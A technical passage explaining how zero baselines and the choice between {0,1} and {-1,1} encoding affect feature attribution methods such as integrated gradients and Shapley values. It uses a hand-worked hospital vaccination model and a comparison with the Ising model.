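# Zero baselines and input encoding in feature attribution

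## Attribution scores and the choice of zero as the reference value

Feature attribution methods explain a machine-learning model's output for a single input. The model takes in a list of numbers, called features, and returns a number such as a probability or a risk score. An attribution method gives each feature a score for how much it contributed to that output. A doctor might use these scores to see which part of a scan led to a diagnosis, and a developer might use them to find out why a model makes a certain mistake.

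Suppose a hospital has a model that estimates the risk of a severe infection. One feature records vaccination, with 1 for vaccinated and 0 for unvaccinated, and being unvaccinated raises the risk score. A doctor asks why an unvaccinated patient's score is high. The explanation lists age and chronic lung disease but omits vaccination because its attribution is exactly 0, even though the model would have returned a clearly lower risk for the same patient with a vaccination. The software is working correctly. Many attribution methods compare each feature with a reference value, usually zero, and the patient's entry for vaccination is already zero.

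### The basic methods

Let $f$ be the model and $x = (x_1, \dots, x_n)$ its input. Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, define an attribution as a list of $n$ contributions, one per feature, relative to a second input $x'$ called the baseline. They justify the baseline by the way people assign blame. Someone who blames a cause for an outcome considers, at least implicitly, what would have happened without that cause, and the baseline represents its absence. Sarpong and Commey (2026), in *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, a survey of the field, hold that every method that splits an output into a sum of contributions needs such a reference point, even if the user never sees it.

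The simplest score has no baseline. The plain gradient is the slope of the output with respect to one feature,

$$\frac{\partial f(x)}{\partial x_i},$$

that is, how fast the output changes when somebody nudges $x_i$ a little. Ancona, Öztireli and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Better Understanding of Gradient-Based Attribution Methods for Deep Neural Networks*, use two investments to show what this leaves out. Let the capital after ten years be $1.05\,x_1 + 10\,x_2$. The slopes are 1.05 and 10, so the next dollar should go into the second investment. But an investor who put \$100,000 into the first and \$1,000 into the second, and who wants to know where the final \$115,000 came from, has to multiply each slope by the amount invested. That gives \$105,000 and \$10,000, and the ranking flips. The product is gradient × input:

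$$x_i \cdot \frac{\partial f(x)}{\partial x_i}.$$

Both scores depend on the slope at a single point, and the slope can be zero there even when the feature matters. Sundararajan and colleagues give the example $f(x) = 1 - \mathrm{ReLU}(1-x)$, where ReLU keeps positive numbers and turns negative ones into 0. The output is 0 at $x=0$ and 1 at $x=2$, but the curve is flat at $x=2$, so the gradient there is 0. *Attributing a deep network's prediction to its input features*, a plain-language companion to their paper on The Unofficial Google Data Science Blog, describes a real image classifier that gave a photograph a score of 0.999961 for "fireboat", while the gradient × input scores of all the pixels added up to 0.000046. Dimming the photograph step by step towards black showed that nearly all of the rise in the classifier's score happened below a fifth of full brightness.

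Integrated gradients (IG) is a response to this problem. It averages the slope along the straight line from the baseline to the input and multiplies the average by the distance the feature has travelled:

$$\mathrm{IG}_i = (x_i - x'_i)\int_0^1 \frac{\partial f\big(x' + \alpha(x-x')\big)}{\partial x_i}\,d\alpha.$$

In practice a program adds up the slopes at some 20 to 300 points on the line.

Occlusion needs no slopes at all. It sets one feature to its baseline value, leaves the others alone, and records the change in output:

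$$f(x) - f(x \text{ with } x_i \text{ replaced by } x'_i).$$

The Shapley value comes from game theory, where it divides a shared cost among players. Sundararajan and Najmi (2020), in *The Many Shapley Values for Model Explanation*, describe several ways of carrying it over to models; the relevant one here uses a fixed baseline. Start from the baseline input, put the features in some order, and switch them one after another to their actual values. Feature $i$ gets the change in output that occurs at its turn, averaged over all possible orders. In symbols, with $N$ for the set of all features and $S$ for the features that come before $i$,

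$$\phi_i = \sum_{S \subseteq N\setminus\{i\}} \frac{|S|!\,(n-|S|-1)!}{n!}\,\big[v(S\cup\{i\}) - v(S)\big],$$

where $v(S)$ is the model's output when the features in $S$ have their actual values and the rest have their baseline values. The fraction is the share of orders in which exactly the members of $S$ precede $i$.

IG and the Shapley value have a property called completeness: the attributions sum to the output at the input minus the output at the baseline,

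$$\sum_i \phi_i = f(x) - f(x').$$

Shapley values sum to $f(x) - f(x')$ because, in any one order, the successive changes in $f$ add up to the total change from $x'$ to $x$. For IG, the same result follows from the fundamental theorem of calculus. The terms $(x_i - x'_i)\,\partial f/\partial x_i$, summed over the features, are the rate at which $f$ changes along the line, and integrating that rate gives the total change. Occlusion and gradient × input have no such guarantee when the model is nonlinear, as the fireboat example shows.

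Sarpong and Commey give a small example that distinguishes the methods well. The model is $f(x_1,x_2) = x_1x_2$ and the input is $(1,1)$, so the output is 1. They compute IG for two baselines and the Shapley value for the first baseline; the other entries follow from the formulas above.

| Method | Scores with baseline (0, 0) | Scores with baseline (1, 0) |
|---|---|---|
| Plain gradient | 1 and 1 | 1 and 1 |
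| Gradient × input | 1 and 1 | no way to enter this baseline |
| Integrated gradients | ½ and ½ | 0 and 1 |
| Occlusion | 1 and 1 | 0 and 1 |
| Shapley value | ½ and ½ | 0 and 1 |

The model, input and output are the same in both columns. The attribution to $x_1$ drops to zero in the second column because its baseline value there is 1, the same as its input value.

### Why a feature at its baseline value scores zero

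That loss of credit is general. If $x_i = x'_i$, then:

- in gradient × input, where $x'_i$ is always 0, the factor $x_i$ is 0;
- in IG, the factor $(x_i - x'_i)$ is 0 and wipes out the integral, however steep the slopes are;
- in occlusion, the replacement puts back the number that was there before, and $f(x) - f(x) = 0$;
- in the Shapley value, switching the feature "on" changes nothing, so $v(S\cup\{i\}) = v(S)$ in every order.

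Sarpong and Commey list this property among the axioms of the field, under the name Missingness. It is therefore intended, and sometimes it is what a user wants. Sundararajan and Najmi give the example of a rejected loan applicant who would like to know what to change. If the baseline uses the applicant's own age, age scores zero, and the explanation covers only things the applicant can change.

A zero baseline can exclude a feature unintentionally. If unvaccinated is encoded as 0 and the baseline is 0, every unvaccinated patient gets a vaccination score of 0, no matter what the model has learned about vaccination. Checking completeness does not reveal the problem, because the scores still sum to $f(x) - f(x')$. The baseline patient is also unvaccinated, so any risk that being unvaccinated adds on its own is included in both $f(x)$ and $f(x')$ and cancels out of the difference.

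The plain gradient is the exception because it has no factor that becomes zero. For the hospital's model, it would give vaccination a negative slope, which is at least a hint that vaccination matters. But in a linear model the slope is the same for every patient, so it doesn't show the doctor that being unvaccinated worsens this patient's prediction.

### Zero baselines that no user chose

A user of IG has to supply a baseline, or at least accept a default. Gradient × input has no place to put one. Shrikumar, Greenside and Kundaje (2017), in *Learning Important Features Through Propagating Activation Differences*, explain that the method nevertheless uses a reference of all zeros. To see why, approximate the model near the actual input by a straight-line function. The difference between the output at $x$ and the output at some reference $x'$ is then roughly

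$$f(x) - f(x') \approx \sum_i (x_i - x'_i)\,\frac{\partial f(x)}{\partial x_i}.$$

When $x' = 0$, the terms of the sum are gradient × input. Zero became the reference value with little discussion. According to Ancona and colleagues, gradient × input began as a way to sharpen attribution maps of images.

Using zero as the reference value is older than neural networks. Analysts who inspect a linear model multiply each coefficient by its feature's value, with categories written as 0 or 1, and look at the largest products. The Unofficial Google Data Science Blog describes this as "an implicit baseline of an input with no features". For a category that does not apply, the product is 0, so the analyst never looks at it. Gradient × input extends the same practice to neural networks and is still in use. *AGOP-IxG* (2026), which compares attribution methods on tabular data, includes the version in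 the software library Captum as one of its standard competitors. The formula multiplies the feature by the slope and contains no baseline.

Layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP) looks quite different at first. It starts with the output score and hands it back through the network, layer by layer, until it reaches the input. In the simplest rule, called LRP-0 in *A Human-Centered Validation of the Explainability-Performance Coefficient* (2026), each neuron divides its score among the units below it in proportion to what each of them sent up, which is the unit's value times the connecting weight:

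$$R_i = \sum_j \frac{x_i w_{ij}}{\sum_{k} x_{k} w_{kj}}\,R_j.$$

An input of 0 sent nothing up, so it gets nothing back.

Suppose a single neuron with bias $b$ computes $\mathrm{ReLU}(\sum_i w_i x_i + b)$, and the denominator of the LRP rule includes the bias. When the neuron is active, its output equals that denominator. The two cancel, and feature $i$ receives $w_i x_i$, which is gradient × input. When the neuron is inactive, both methods give 0. *Not Just a Black Box* (2016) proves this equivalence for whole networks with piecewise linear activations. Ancona and colleagues add that it fails for other activation functions, such as the sigmoid, and that LRP scores can then become erratic. Whether or not the equivalence holds, the numerator of the LRP rule still contains $x_i$.

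### The original case for zero

Sundararajan and colleagues chose a zero baseline to meet two requirements. First, the model's score at the baseline should be near zero. Completeness then gives $\sum_i \phi_i \approx f(x)$, so a user can ignore the baseline and treat the attributions as shares of the output itself. Second, the baseline should contain no signal at all. They argue that a low score is not enough for this, because a very slightly perturbed picture of a microscope could score zero for "elephant" and still leave traces of itself in the attributions if used as the baseline. A black image avoids this problem because it contains no signal. They concede that an image of pure noise would also work, and prefer black partly because it gives cleaner pictures of edges. For text, they use a vector of zeros in place of each word, for separate reasons related to how training shapes word vectors.

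The zero baseline also has a precedent in cost sharing, the economic theory from which IG takes its mathematics. There, the features are the participants' demands and the baseline is zero demand. Few people would object to the result that someone who demands nothing owes nothing. The analogy suits a pixel that adds light to a picture, but it is poor for a vaccination record, where 0 means unvaccinated and being unvaccinated raises the risk.

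Ancona and colleagues justify zero differently, by how a network computes its output. Each layer multiplies its inputs by weights, adds biases and applies an activation function. If all biases are zero and the activation function maps 0 to 0, as ReLU does, an input of zeros produces zeros in every layer, so the output for every class is also zero. Real networks do have biases, but Ancona and colleagues report that the output for a zero input is still often near zero. They call the choice of zero "reasonable, although arbitrary".

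That argument seems about right, but it supports less than people tend to claim. It concerns the network's output at zero, not what a zero in the data means. *On the notion of missingness for path attribution explainability methods* (2025) makes this distinction for medical images. A baseline has "basic missingness" if the classifier's score for the disease is near zero. "Semantic missingness" also requires the baseline to be a plausible image, close to the patient's own but without the disease. A black rectangle can have basic missingness, but it lacks semantic missingness because it doesn't show a healthy patient. The all-zeros baseline for the hospital's risk model may lack even basic missingness, since it represents an unvaccinated patient, whose score already includes the extra risk. Sundararajan and colleagues told developers to check the score at the baseline, and that quick check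 would be worthwhile here.

Zero has remained the default despite criticism. Sarpong and Commey write that it is "often pathological", and *FRInGe* (2026), which proposes a variant of IG, says the baseline is "not a benign implementation detail" because different baselines can lead to qualitatively different explanations. *XAI-Units* (2025), a benchmark that tests attribution methods on models with known correct answers, still uses zero unless otherwise specified, because people typically consider it neutral. It calculates the correct answers relative to the same baseline, so it can hardly penalise a method for giving no attribution to inputs whose value is zero.

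### Zero as a value and zero as "missing"

Ancona and colleagues point out that a neural network has a fixed number of inputs, and nobody can remove one without retraining the network. To simulate a missing feature, a method has to replace its value with another that the feature could have had. The same number can then be either a real input or a placeholder for "missing". In the hospital's table, 0 under vaccination is a fact about the patient, but the attribution formula also uses 0 to mean that vaccination is left out, and the calculation is the same in both cases. One way to avoid relying on a single placeholder is to average over many plausible replacements, though Ancona and colleagues found the version available for images extremely slow and only marginally better.

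Which facts register as a difference between the input and the baseline depends on the encoding, the rule that turns a fact into a number. For MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits, Shrikumar and colleagues use an all-zeros reference because zero is the background of the images. They suggest choosing a reference by asking "what am I interested in measuring differences against?", and the empty background is a fair answer for white strokes on black. Ancona and colleagues rescaled the same images so that the background is −1 and the strokes are 1, which makes their zero baseline a mid-grey. In one of their tests, IG gave high scores to the empty space in the middle of a handwritten 0, and they remark that the absence of strokes there might well be a good clue for that digit. If the background and baseline had both been 0, those pixels would have scored 0 and the attribution would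 not have shown this clue.

They also tested whether the clue was real by setting pixels to zero one at a time in the order of their scores. For roughly the first 20 pixels, the occlusion ranking changed the output more, and after that the IG ranking did. They interpret this as evidence that empty pixels matter little individually but a good deal together. Setting a pixel to zero turns it the same grey as the baseline, so the test is not an independent check on the baseline.

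*Explainable AI for Geoscientific Regression* (2026) mentions that an explicit baseline makes the user's question clear. The user can also change the baseline when the encoding changes. Sundararajan and Najmi use the term affine scale invariance for the property that a temperature's attribution should not depend on whether it is recorded in Celsius or Fahrenheit. If a feature is recoded as $u = c\,x + d$ and the model is adjusted so that its outputs stay the same, the distance from the baseline becomes $c\,(x_i - x'_i)$ and the slope with respect to the feature is divided by $c$, so their product in IG is unchanged. The Shapley value with a fixed baseline has the same property. Both results hold only if the baseline is recoded too. When a hospital changes unvaccinated from 0 to −1 and keeps vaccinated at 1, the old baseline of 0 becomes −1. A user who leaves it at 0 is now comparing each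 patient with someone halfway between vaccinated and unvaccinated, and an unvaccinated patient's score can be nonzero. IG, occlusion and the Shapley value let the user choose the comparison, whereas gradient × input and basic LRP measure from 0 under either encoding because their formulas have no adjustable baseline.

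## A small model worked by hand with {0,1} and {-1,1} inputs

Cut the hospital's model down to two features, fever and vaccination, and let the risk score be

$$f = -1 + 1\cdot\text{fever} - 4\cdot\text{vaccinated},$$

with 1 for yes and 0 for no. A fever raises the score by 1 and a vaccination lowers it by 4. The patient has a fever and no vaccination, so the score is $-1 + 1 - 0 = 0$. If the hospital turns scores into probabilities with the usual logistic function, a score of 0 means a 50% risk. The same patient with a vaccination would score −4, a risk of about 2%.

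A linear model is convenient because the choice of method hardly matters. Ancona and colleagues prove that gradient × input, IG, LRP and occlusion give the same attributions for a linear model when the baseline is zero. The Shapley value does too, since switching on a feature changes a linear score by the same amount regardless of which features are already on. Each feature gets its weight times the difference between its value and the baseline.

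### One patient, two encodings

When 0 encodes "no" and the baseline is zero, fever gets $1\cdot(1-0) = +1$ and vaccination gets $-4\cdot(0-0) = 0$. Completeness holds because the baseline patient scores −1 and $0-(-1) = 1 + 0$. A ranked explanation would put fever at the top and leave vaccination out.

Now suppose another programmer writes 1 for yes and −1 for no. The conversion is $s = 2x - 1$, or $x = (s+1)/2$, and substituting it into the model gives

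$$f = -1 + \frac{s_1+1}{2} - 4\cdot\frac{s_2+1}{2} = -2.5 + 0.5\,s_1 - 2\,s_2.$$

This is the same function, so all four possible patients keep their scores. For our patient, $s = (1,-1)$ and the score is still $-2.5 + 0.5 + 2 = 0$. But with a zero baseline, fever now gets +0.5 and the missing vaccination gets $-2\cdot(-1) = +2$, so their ranking has reversed. Completeness still holds, because the attributions sum to $0-(-2.5) = 2.5$.

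Renaming a column can have an even larger effect. If the inputs are again 0 and 1, but the second column is called "unvaccinated" and is 1 for patients without a vaccination, the model becomes $f = -5 + \text{fever} + 4\cdot\text{unvaccinated}$. The patient's lack of a vaccination, which scored 0 under the old name, now scores +4. In {-1,1} the same renaming flips the sign of both the input and its weight, so the score stays at +2. An advantage of {-1,1} is that yes and no are equally far from zero, so it doesn't matter which of them the column's name refers to.

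### A baseline from the population

A hospital could also compare the patient with its average patient. Suppose 5% of its patients have a fever and 90% have a vaccination. In {0,1} the baseline is then (0.05, 0.9), and the attributions are

$$1\cdot(1-0.05) = +0.95 \qquad\text{and}\qquad -4\cdot(0-0.9) = +3.6.$$

The average patient scores $-1 + 0.05 - 3.6 = -4.55$, which matches the sum of 4.55 in magnitude. Many analysts use this baseline without choosing it, because they standardise each column before training. They subtract the column's mean and divide by its standard deviation, so zero represents the original mean.

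In a region where only 1% of patients are vaccinated, the same calculation gives the missing vaccination $-4\cdot(0-0.01) = +0.04$, while fever still gets +0.95. The small value makes sense as a measure of what sets this patient apart, because almost nobody there is vaccinated. It would be a poor guide for a doctor deciding whether to vaccinate, since a vaccination would still lower the score by 4.

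All of these results fit one pattern. The missing vaccination scores $4p$, where $p$ is the baseline's value for "vaccinated" on the {0,1} scale.

| Encoding and baseline | $p$ | Fever | No vaccination | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| {0,1}, column "vaccinated", zero | 0 | +1 | 0 | 1 |
| {0,1}, population mean, 1% vaccinated | 0.01 | +0.95 | +0.04 | 0.99 |
| {-1,1}, zero | 0.5 | +0.5 | +2 | 2.5 |
| {0,1}, population mean, 90% vaccinated | 0.9 | +0.95 | +3.6 | 4.55 |
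| {0,1}, column "unvaccinated", zero | 1 | +1 | +4 | 5 |

### Why recoding moves the baseline

The pattern also holds beyond linear models. Let $f$ be any differentiable model, and suppose we recode each feature by its own linear rule, $u_i = c_i x_i + d_i$ with $c_i \neq 0$. We recode the baseline by the same rule, $u'_i = c_i x'_i + d_i$. Let $g$ be the adjusted model, so that $g(u) = f(x)$ for every input.

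As with a change from Celsius to Fahrenheit, the distance from the baseline is multiplied by $c_i$ and the slope is divided by it. For the two factors to cancel in IG, the slopes must also come from the same inputs, so we have to check that the recoded line runs through them. It does, because for every fraction $\alpha$ of the way

$$u'_i + \alpha(u_i - u'_i) = c_i\big(x'_i + \alpha(x_i - x'_i)\big) + d_i.$$

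The attribution is therefore unchanged, even when every feature has its own rule.

For {-1,1} the rule has $c = 2$ and $d = -1$, so a zero baseline $u' = 0$ corresponds to a baseline of $x' = 1/2$ in {0,1}. For the renamed column, $c = -1$ and $d = 1$, so a zero baseline corresponds to "vaccinated = 1". IG satisfies input invariance, meaning that a harmless recoding doesn't change its explanations, as long as the user recodes the baseline in the same way as the inputs.

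Sundararajan and Najmi use the same invariance in the opposite direction in a proof about cost sharing. They shift each feature by its baseline value, flipping its sign where necessary, so that the baseline becomes zero. Any baseline can be encoded as zero this way, so choosing an encoding with the baseline fixed at zero is the same decision as choosing a baseline with the encoding fixed.

The proof requires a linear rule. If a feature is replaced by its logarithm, the straight line between baseline and input passes through different inputs, so IG generally changes. The Shapley value with a fixed baseline stays the same under any one-to-one recoding of single features, because computing it only requires evaluating the model at inputs that combine values from $x$ and $x'$.

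### Two rules with interactions

In the linear model a vaccination has the same effect on everybody. Two small logical rules show what happens when the effect of one feature depends on the other. The rule "x₁ and not x₂" outputs 1 only if the first feature is present and the second absent, like an alarm for patients with a fever and no vaccination. XNOR outputs 1 if both features have the same value. As formulas,

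$$\text{AND-NOT} = x_1 - x_1x_2, \qquad \text{XNOR} = 1 - x_1 - x_2 + 2x_1x_2.$$

Substituting $x = (s+1)/2$ turns them into

$$\text{AND-NOT} = \tfrac14(1 + s_1 - s_2 - s_1s_2), \qquad \text{XNOR} = \tfrac12(1 + s_1s_2).$$

These formulas are multilinear, meaning that each is a straight-line function of either feature when the other is fixed. With a zero baseline, we can compute IG for such a formula term by term. A constant adds nothing to either feature's attribution, and a term with one feature counts entirely toward that feature's attribution. For a product $w\,x_1x_2$, the slope with respect to $x_1$ is $w\,x_2$. At a fraction $\alpha$ of the way from zero to the input, this slope is $w\,\alpha x_2$, which averages $\frac12 w\,x_2$ along the path. Multiplying this average by $x_1$ gives half the product's value, and by symmetry $x_2$ gets the other half.

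AND-NOT outputs 1 for the patient with a fever and no vaccination. In {0,1} the input is (1, 0). The term $x_1$ adds 1 to fever's attribution and the product term is zero, so the attributions are (1, 0). In {-1,1} the input is (1, −1), and each of the terms $\frac14 s_1$, $-\frac14 s_2$ and $-\frac14 s_1s_2$ equals $+\frac14$. Each feature gets the 1/4 from its own term plus half of the 1/4 from the product term, so the attributions are (3/8, 3/8). They sum to 3/4, the output of 1 minus the baseline output of 1/4.

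XNOR with both features absent is a starker case. In {0,1}, the input (0, 0) is the baseline itself, so the attributions are (0, 0), which satisfy completeness because $0 = 1 - 1$. The rule outputs 1 because both features are absent, but the attributions give neither absence any credit. In {-1,1}, the product term is $\frac12\cdot(-1)\cdot(-1) = \frac12$, and each feature gets 1/4.

In *CAFE*, Dejl, Ayoobi and colleagues (2023) study an XNOR network at (1, 1), where both features are present, with (0, 0) as the baseline. They report that gradient × input, LRP, IG and two versions of DeepLIFT, the method of Shrikumar and colleagues, all assign zero to both inputs. They consider this a failure because the network used both features and their effects cancelled out. The cause differs from that in the unvaccinated patient's case, since both inputs are a full step away from the baseline. By the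 term-by-term rule, each feature gets −1 from its own term and +1 as its half of $2x_1x_2$.

Dejl and colleagues' method, CAFE, keeps positive and negative effects separate. In its most sensitive setting, it gives each input both +1 and −1, which is more informative than a zero. But it would not help at (0, 0), because its first step gives each feature a starting score equal to its distance from the reference, which is zero there.

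### The price of {-1,1}

Zero is a problematic baseline for {-1,1}, even though the calculations so far might seem to favor that encoding. An input of (0, 0) represents a patient with half a fever and half a vaccination. No such patient exists, so the network is never trained on one, and its output there depends largely on how it happens to interpolate between valid inputs.

The multilinear formulas are one way to define outputs between the four possible patients. Another is the network $\mathrm{ReLU}(x_1 - x_2)$, which matches AND-NOT on all four. At the halfway point (1/2, 1/2), the network outputs 0, whereas the multilinear formula gives 1/4. Along the line from (1/2, 1/2) to (1, 0), the network's slopes are 1 and −1 and the distances are 1/2 and −1/2, so IG gives (1/2, 1/2) instead of the multilinear formula's (3/8, 3/8).

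For XNOR the difference decides whether the absence shows up at all. Consider

$$1 - \mathrm{ReLU}(x_1 - x_2) - \mathrm{ReLU}(x_2 - x_1),$$

which fits Dejl and colleagues' description of their network. It is correct for all four inputs. Between (1/2, 1/2) and (0, 0) the two features are always equal, so the output is 1 all along the line and IG gives (0, 0). The multilinear formula gave (1/4, 1/4). Switching to {-1,1} doesn't guarantee that an important absence gets a score.

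IG with a {0,1} baseline crosses the same in-between region whenever two or more features differ from the baseline. Both ends of its path are possible patients, so the network's outputs in that region can change how the total is divided among the features, but not the total itself. With a half-present baseline, the total depends on those outputs too. Occlusion and the Shapley value evaluate the network only at possible patients when the baseline is {0,1}, but they need its output for fractional patients when the baseline is half-present.

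*Constructing sensible baselines for Integrated Gradients* (2024) says that a baseline should come from the data distribution and make physical sense, and criticises the all-zeros vector where some features cannot take the value 0. The all-zeros baseline meets that standard with {0,1} inputs, since unvaccinated patients without a fever are common enough, but not with {-1,1} inputs, where no patient has the value 0. However, any realistic baseline for a yes-or-no feature matches the actual value of some patients, and the feature scores zero for all of them. Changing the baseline to "vaccinated" would give the vaccinated patients that zero score instead.

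Averaging over several realistic baselines avoids both problems. For AND-NOT at (1, 0), the Shapley values are:

| Baseline | x₁ | x₂ |
|---|---|---|
| (0, 0) | 1 | 0 |
| (1, 1) | 0 | 1 |
| (0, 1) | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| (1, 0) | 0 | 0 |
| Average | 3/8 | 3/8 |

The average equals the {-1,1} result for the multilinear formula, and computing it doesn't require the model's output for half a vaccination. The same procedure gives (1/4, 1/4) for XNOR at (0, 0), whichever network computes the rule. Sundararajan and Najmi call this approach Random Baseline Shapley. Weighting the four patients equally describes a population in which half the people have a fever and half are vaccinated, independently of each other. Using a zero baseline in {-1,1} amounts to assuming that population. If a hospital draws its baselines from real records, they reflect its own rates of fever and vaccination.

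With $m$ yes-or-no features there are $2^m$ possible baselines, which takes too much computation to cover in full, so in practice a program has to sample them. Expected gradients, which averages IG over sampled baselines, takes less computation, but the line from each baseline to the input can still pass through patients with fractional feature values.

Hama, Mase and Owen (2022), in *Deletion and Insertion Tests in Regression Models*, compare three ways of using IG on yes-or-no features. The first treats the features as ordinary numbers between 0 and 1, the second replaces the model with its multilinear formula, and the third makes each feature jump from one value to the other somewhere along the path. With the multilinear formula, IG equals the Shapley value, but the number of model calls needed to evaluate the formula doubles with every yes-or-no feature. Averaging over all orders of the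 jumps also becomes impractical as the number of features grows. They recommend treating the features as ordinary numbers, mainly because it is fast.

They tested this on house prices in Bangalore, using 38 features, 36 of them yes-or-no. For each of 391 houses, they chose a reference house and switched the features to its values one at a time, in order of their attribution scores. They then measured the area between the curve of predictions and a straight line. A larger area means a better ordering. When the features expected to raise the price most went first, Kernel SHAP, an approximation to the Shapley value, scored 0.628 and IG scored 0.572, compared with −0.020 for a random order. In the opposite direction, the two methods nearly tied, at 0.423 and 0.422.

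So the in-between values did little harm there. The references were real houses, though, so we can infer little from the result about baselines that could never occur. A second data set, on electron collisions at the particle-physics laboratory CERN, comes closer to testing such baselines, because a particle's charge is either +1 or −1. When Hama and colleagues use the average of all features as the reference, its charge is close to zero, and they call such points "necessarily unphysical". IG again came close to Kernel SHAP. But the test moved the features towards the same unphysical reference that the methods had used, so it doesn't show whether that reference was a good choice.

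### The same choice in the Ising model

Psychologists have run into the encoding problem independently of feature attribution. The Ising model comes from physics, where it describes how the spins of atoms, coded as 1 and −1, influence each other. Psychologists use it for symptoms and usually code them as 1 for present and 0 for absent. For two variables the model is

$$P(x_1,x_2) = \frac{1}{Z}\exp(\alpha_1x_1 + \alpha_2x_2 + \beta x_1x_2).$$

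The $\alpha$'s are called thresholds, $\beta$ is the interaction, and $Z$ scales the probabilities so that they add up to 1.

Haslbeck, Epskamp and colleagues (2018), in *Interpreting the Ising Model*, generated 1,000 observations of two variables and fitted the model in both encodings.

| | {0,1} | {-1,1} |
|---|---|---|
| Each threshold | 0.251 | 0.318 |
| Interaction | 0.770 | 0.193 |
| Probability that both are absent | 0.14 | 0.14 |
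| Probability of each mixed state | 0.18 | 0.18 |
| Probability that both are present | 0.50 | 0.50 |

The fitted probabilities are identical, so no amount of such data could show which encoding is right. To see where the different parameters come from, write $\alpha^*$ and $\beta^*$ for the {0,1} parameters and substitute $x = (s+1)/2$:

$$\beta^* x_1x_2 = \frac{\beta^*}{4}(s_1s_2 + s_1 + s_2 + 1), \qquad \alpha^*_1x_1 = \frac{\alpha^*_1}{2}(s_1 + 1).$$

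Collecting the terms gives

$$\beta = \frac{\beta^*}{4}, \qquad \alpha_1 = \frac{\alpha^*_1}{2} + \frac{\beta^*}{4},$$

and the constants disappear into $Z$. With the fitted numbers, $0.770/4 \approx 0.193$ and $0.251/2 + 0.770/4 \approx 0.318$. A product term in {0,1} turns into a smaller product term plus a separate term for each variable. AND-NOT behaves in the same way. In {0,1} it has no term for $x_2$ alone, so $x_2$ can only earn credit through a product that vanishes when $x_2 = 0$. In {-1,1} it has the term $-\frac14 s_2$.

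The parameters also mean different things in the two encodings. In {0,1} the interaction term is nonzero only when both variables are 1, so a larger interaction makes that state more likely relative to the other three. In {-1,1} a larger interaction makes the two states where the variables agree more likely relative to the two where they disagree. A threshold in {0,1} describes a variable's tendency when all the others are 0, while in {-1,1} it describes the variable's tendency averaged over the states of the others.

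For a person with neither symptom, every term in the exponent is zero with {0,1} inputs. With {-1,1} inputs, the terms are −0.318, −0.318 and +0.193, and IG with a zero baseline would give each absent symptom an attribution of about −0.22.

Haslbeck and colleagues advise researchers to choose the encoding based on what they believe about the subject. Fatigue plausibly leads to poor concentration, but it is less clear that a lack of fatigue improves concentration, and {0,1} assumes that an absence has no influence. They consider {-1,1} more plausible for opposites such as agreeing and disagreeing with a statement. This is good advice for attribution too, except that training has already determined whether the network depends on absences, so an analyst's belief about vaccination should not decide whether the explanation includes that dependence.

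The choice of encoding can reverse a scientific conclusion. Haslbeck and colleagues simulated ten connected variables with all thresholds at zero and raised every interaction from 0 to 0.1 and then to 0.2. With {0,1} encoding, the average number of active variables rose from 5. With {-1,1}, it stayed at 5, but states with nearly all variables on or nearly all off became more common. Cramer and colleagues (2016) had concluded from a {0,1} model that densely connected networks of symptoms are pathological, and Haslbeck and colleagues show that this conclusion depends on the encoding.

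The conversion formulas explain the discrepancy. Interactions of 0.1 with zero thresholds in {0,1} correspond to interactions of 0.025 and thresholds of $9 \cdot 0.1/4 = 0.225$ in {-1,1}, and positive thresholds push the variables towards 1. Raising the interactions while leaving the thresholds at zero is therefore a different change in each encoding, and comparing an input with zero is likewise a different comparison.

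The two encodings may not be equivalent in practice when researchers fit Ising models with a penalty that caps the total size of the interactions, as they often do. A cap of $c$ in {0,1} corresponds to $c/4$ in {-1,1}, and software tries only a limited list of caps. Haslbeck and colleagues point out that the two encodings can then produce models with different probabilities. The recoding proof for IG has the same limit, because it assumes that the existing model is adjusted exactly. If a hospital recodes its table and trains a new network, that network may make different predictions, and some of the change in the explanations may reflect a real difference between the networks.

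### Is the zero an error?

Researchers disagree about whether the unvaccinated patient's score of 0 is a mistake. *Attributions Beyond Neural Networks* (2022), which applies attribution methods to linear optimisation problems, treats such a zero as correct because, if a feature has not changed from the baseline, "it can not be responsible for any change in the output". Sarpong and Commey similarly conclude from their two-baseline example that both answers are valid but address different questions.

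On this view, (+1, 0) correctly explains why the patient's score is higher than that of an unvaccinated person without a fever. The analyst would be at fault only for publishing the numbers without saying that this person is the baseline. Sarpong and Commey therefore propose a checklist of assumptions that studies should report. The scores are also consistent with the axioms behind IG. One of these, Sensitivity-(a), requires a nonzero score for a feature when it is the only one that differs from the baseline and the outputs differ, but the patient's vaccination status does not differ from the baseline.

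Mucsányi, Kirchhof and colleagues (2023) take the opposite view in their textbook *Trustworthy Machine Learning*. They call it problematic that a value which happens to match the one chosen for "missing" "might matter a lot for the prediction but might not be attributed at all". One disadvantage of the zero baseline listed in *Understanding Integrated Gradients with SmoothTaylor for Deep Neural Network Attribution* (2020) is that inputs at or near zero never appear on attribution maps. *Constructing sensible baselines for Integrated Gradients* describes IG as "blind to the common information" in the baseline and the input. The worry is that people will misread the scores. A doctor who sees 0 next to vaccination, for example, will probably conclude that vaccination was unimportant.

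A feature scores 0 if the model ignores it, as the axioms require. It also scores 0 if it is at its baseline value, or if its effects cancel, as in XNOR at (1, 1), so a reader can't tell from the score alone which case applies. Naming the baseline helps only a little. If a patient and the comparison patient are both unvaccinated, a doctor can work out that vaccination had to score 0, but not whether the model uses it.

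The zero can also mislead people about the other features. *Attributions Beyond Neural Networks* notes that when one of two features stays at its baseline value, completeness requires the other to receive credit for the whole difference. In the AND-NOT alarm, fever therefore gets a credit of 1, although a fever in a vaccinated patient would not have set off the alarm.

The defenders of the zero baseline seem right that the calculation contains no error, but stating the baseline helps less than they suggest. It makes the number a correct answer to the stated question, which is not the question the doctor asked.

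### Contribution and sensitivity

Part of the disagreement disappears once we separate contribution from sensitivity. A feature's contribution is its share of the difference between the output and the baseline's output. Its sensitivity is how strongly the output would respond if the feature changed. Ancona and colleagues call methods that measure contribution global and methods that measure sensitivity local. They recommend contributions for finding the effect that the "presence of a feature" has on the output, which explains why an absent feature gets a contribution of zero.

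*Guidelines For The Choice Of The Baseline in XAI Attribution Methods* (2025) splits IG into the two factors that the formula multiplies. It calls the distance from the baseline Delta and the average slope along the line Cumulated Gradients. For the patient in the linear model they are:

| | Distance | Average slope | Attribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fever, {0,1} | 1 | 1 | +1 |
| Vaccination, {0,1} | 0 | −4 | 0 |
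| Fever, {-1,1} | 1 | 0.5 | +0.5 |
| Vaccination, {-1,1} | −1 | −2 | +2 |

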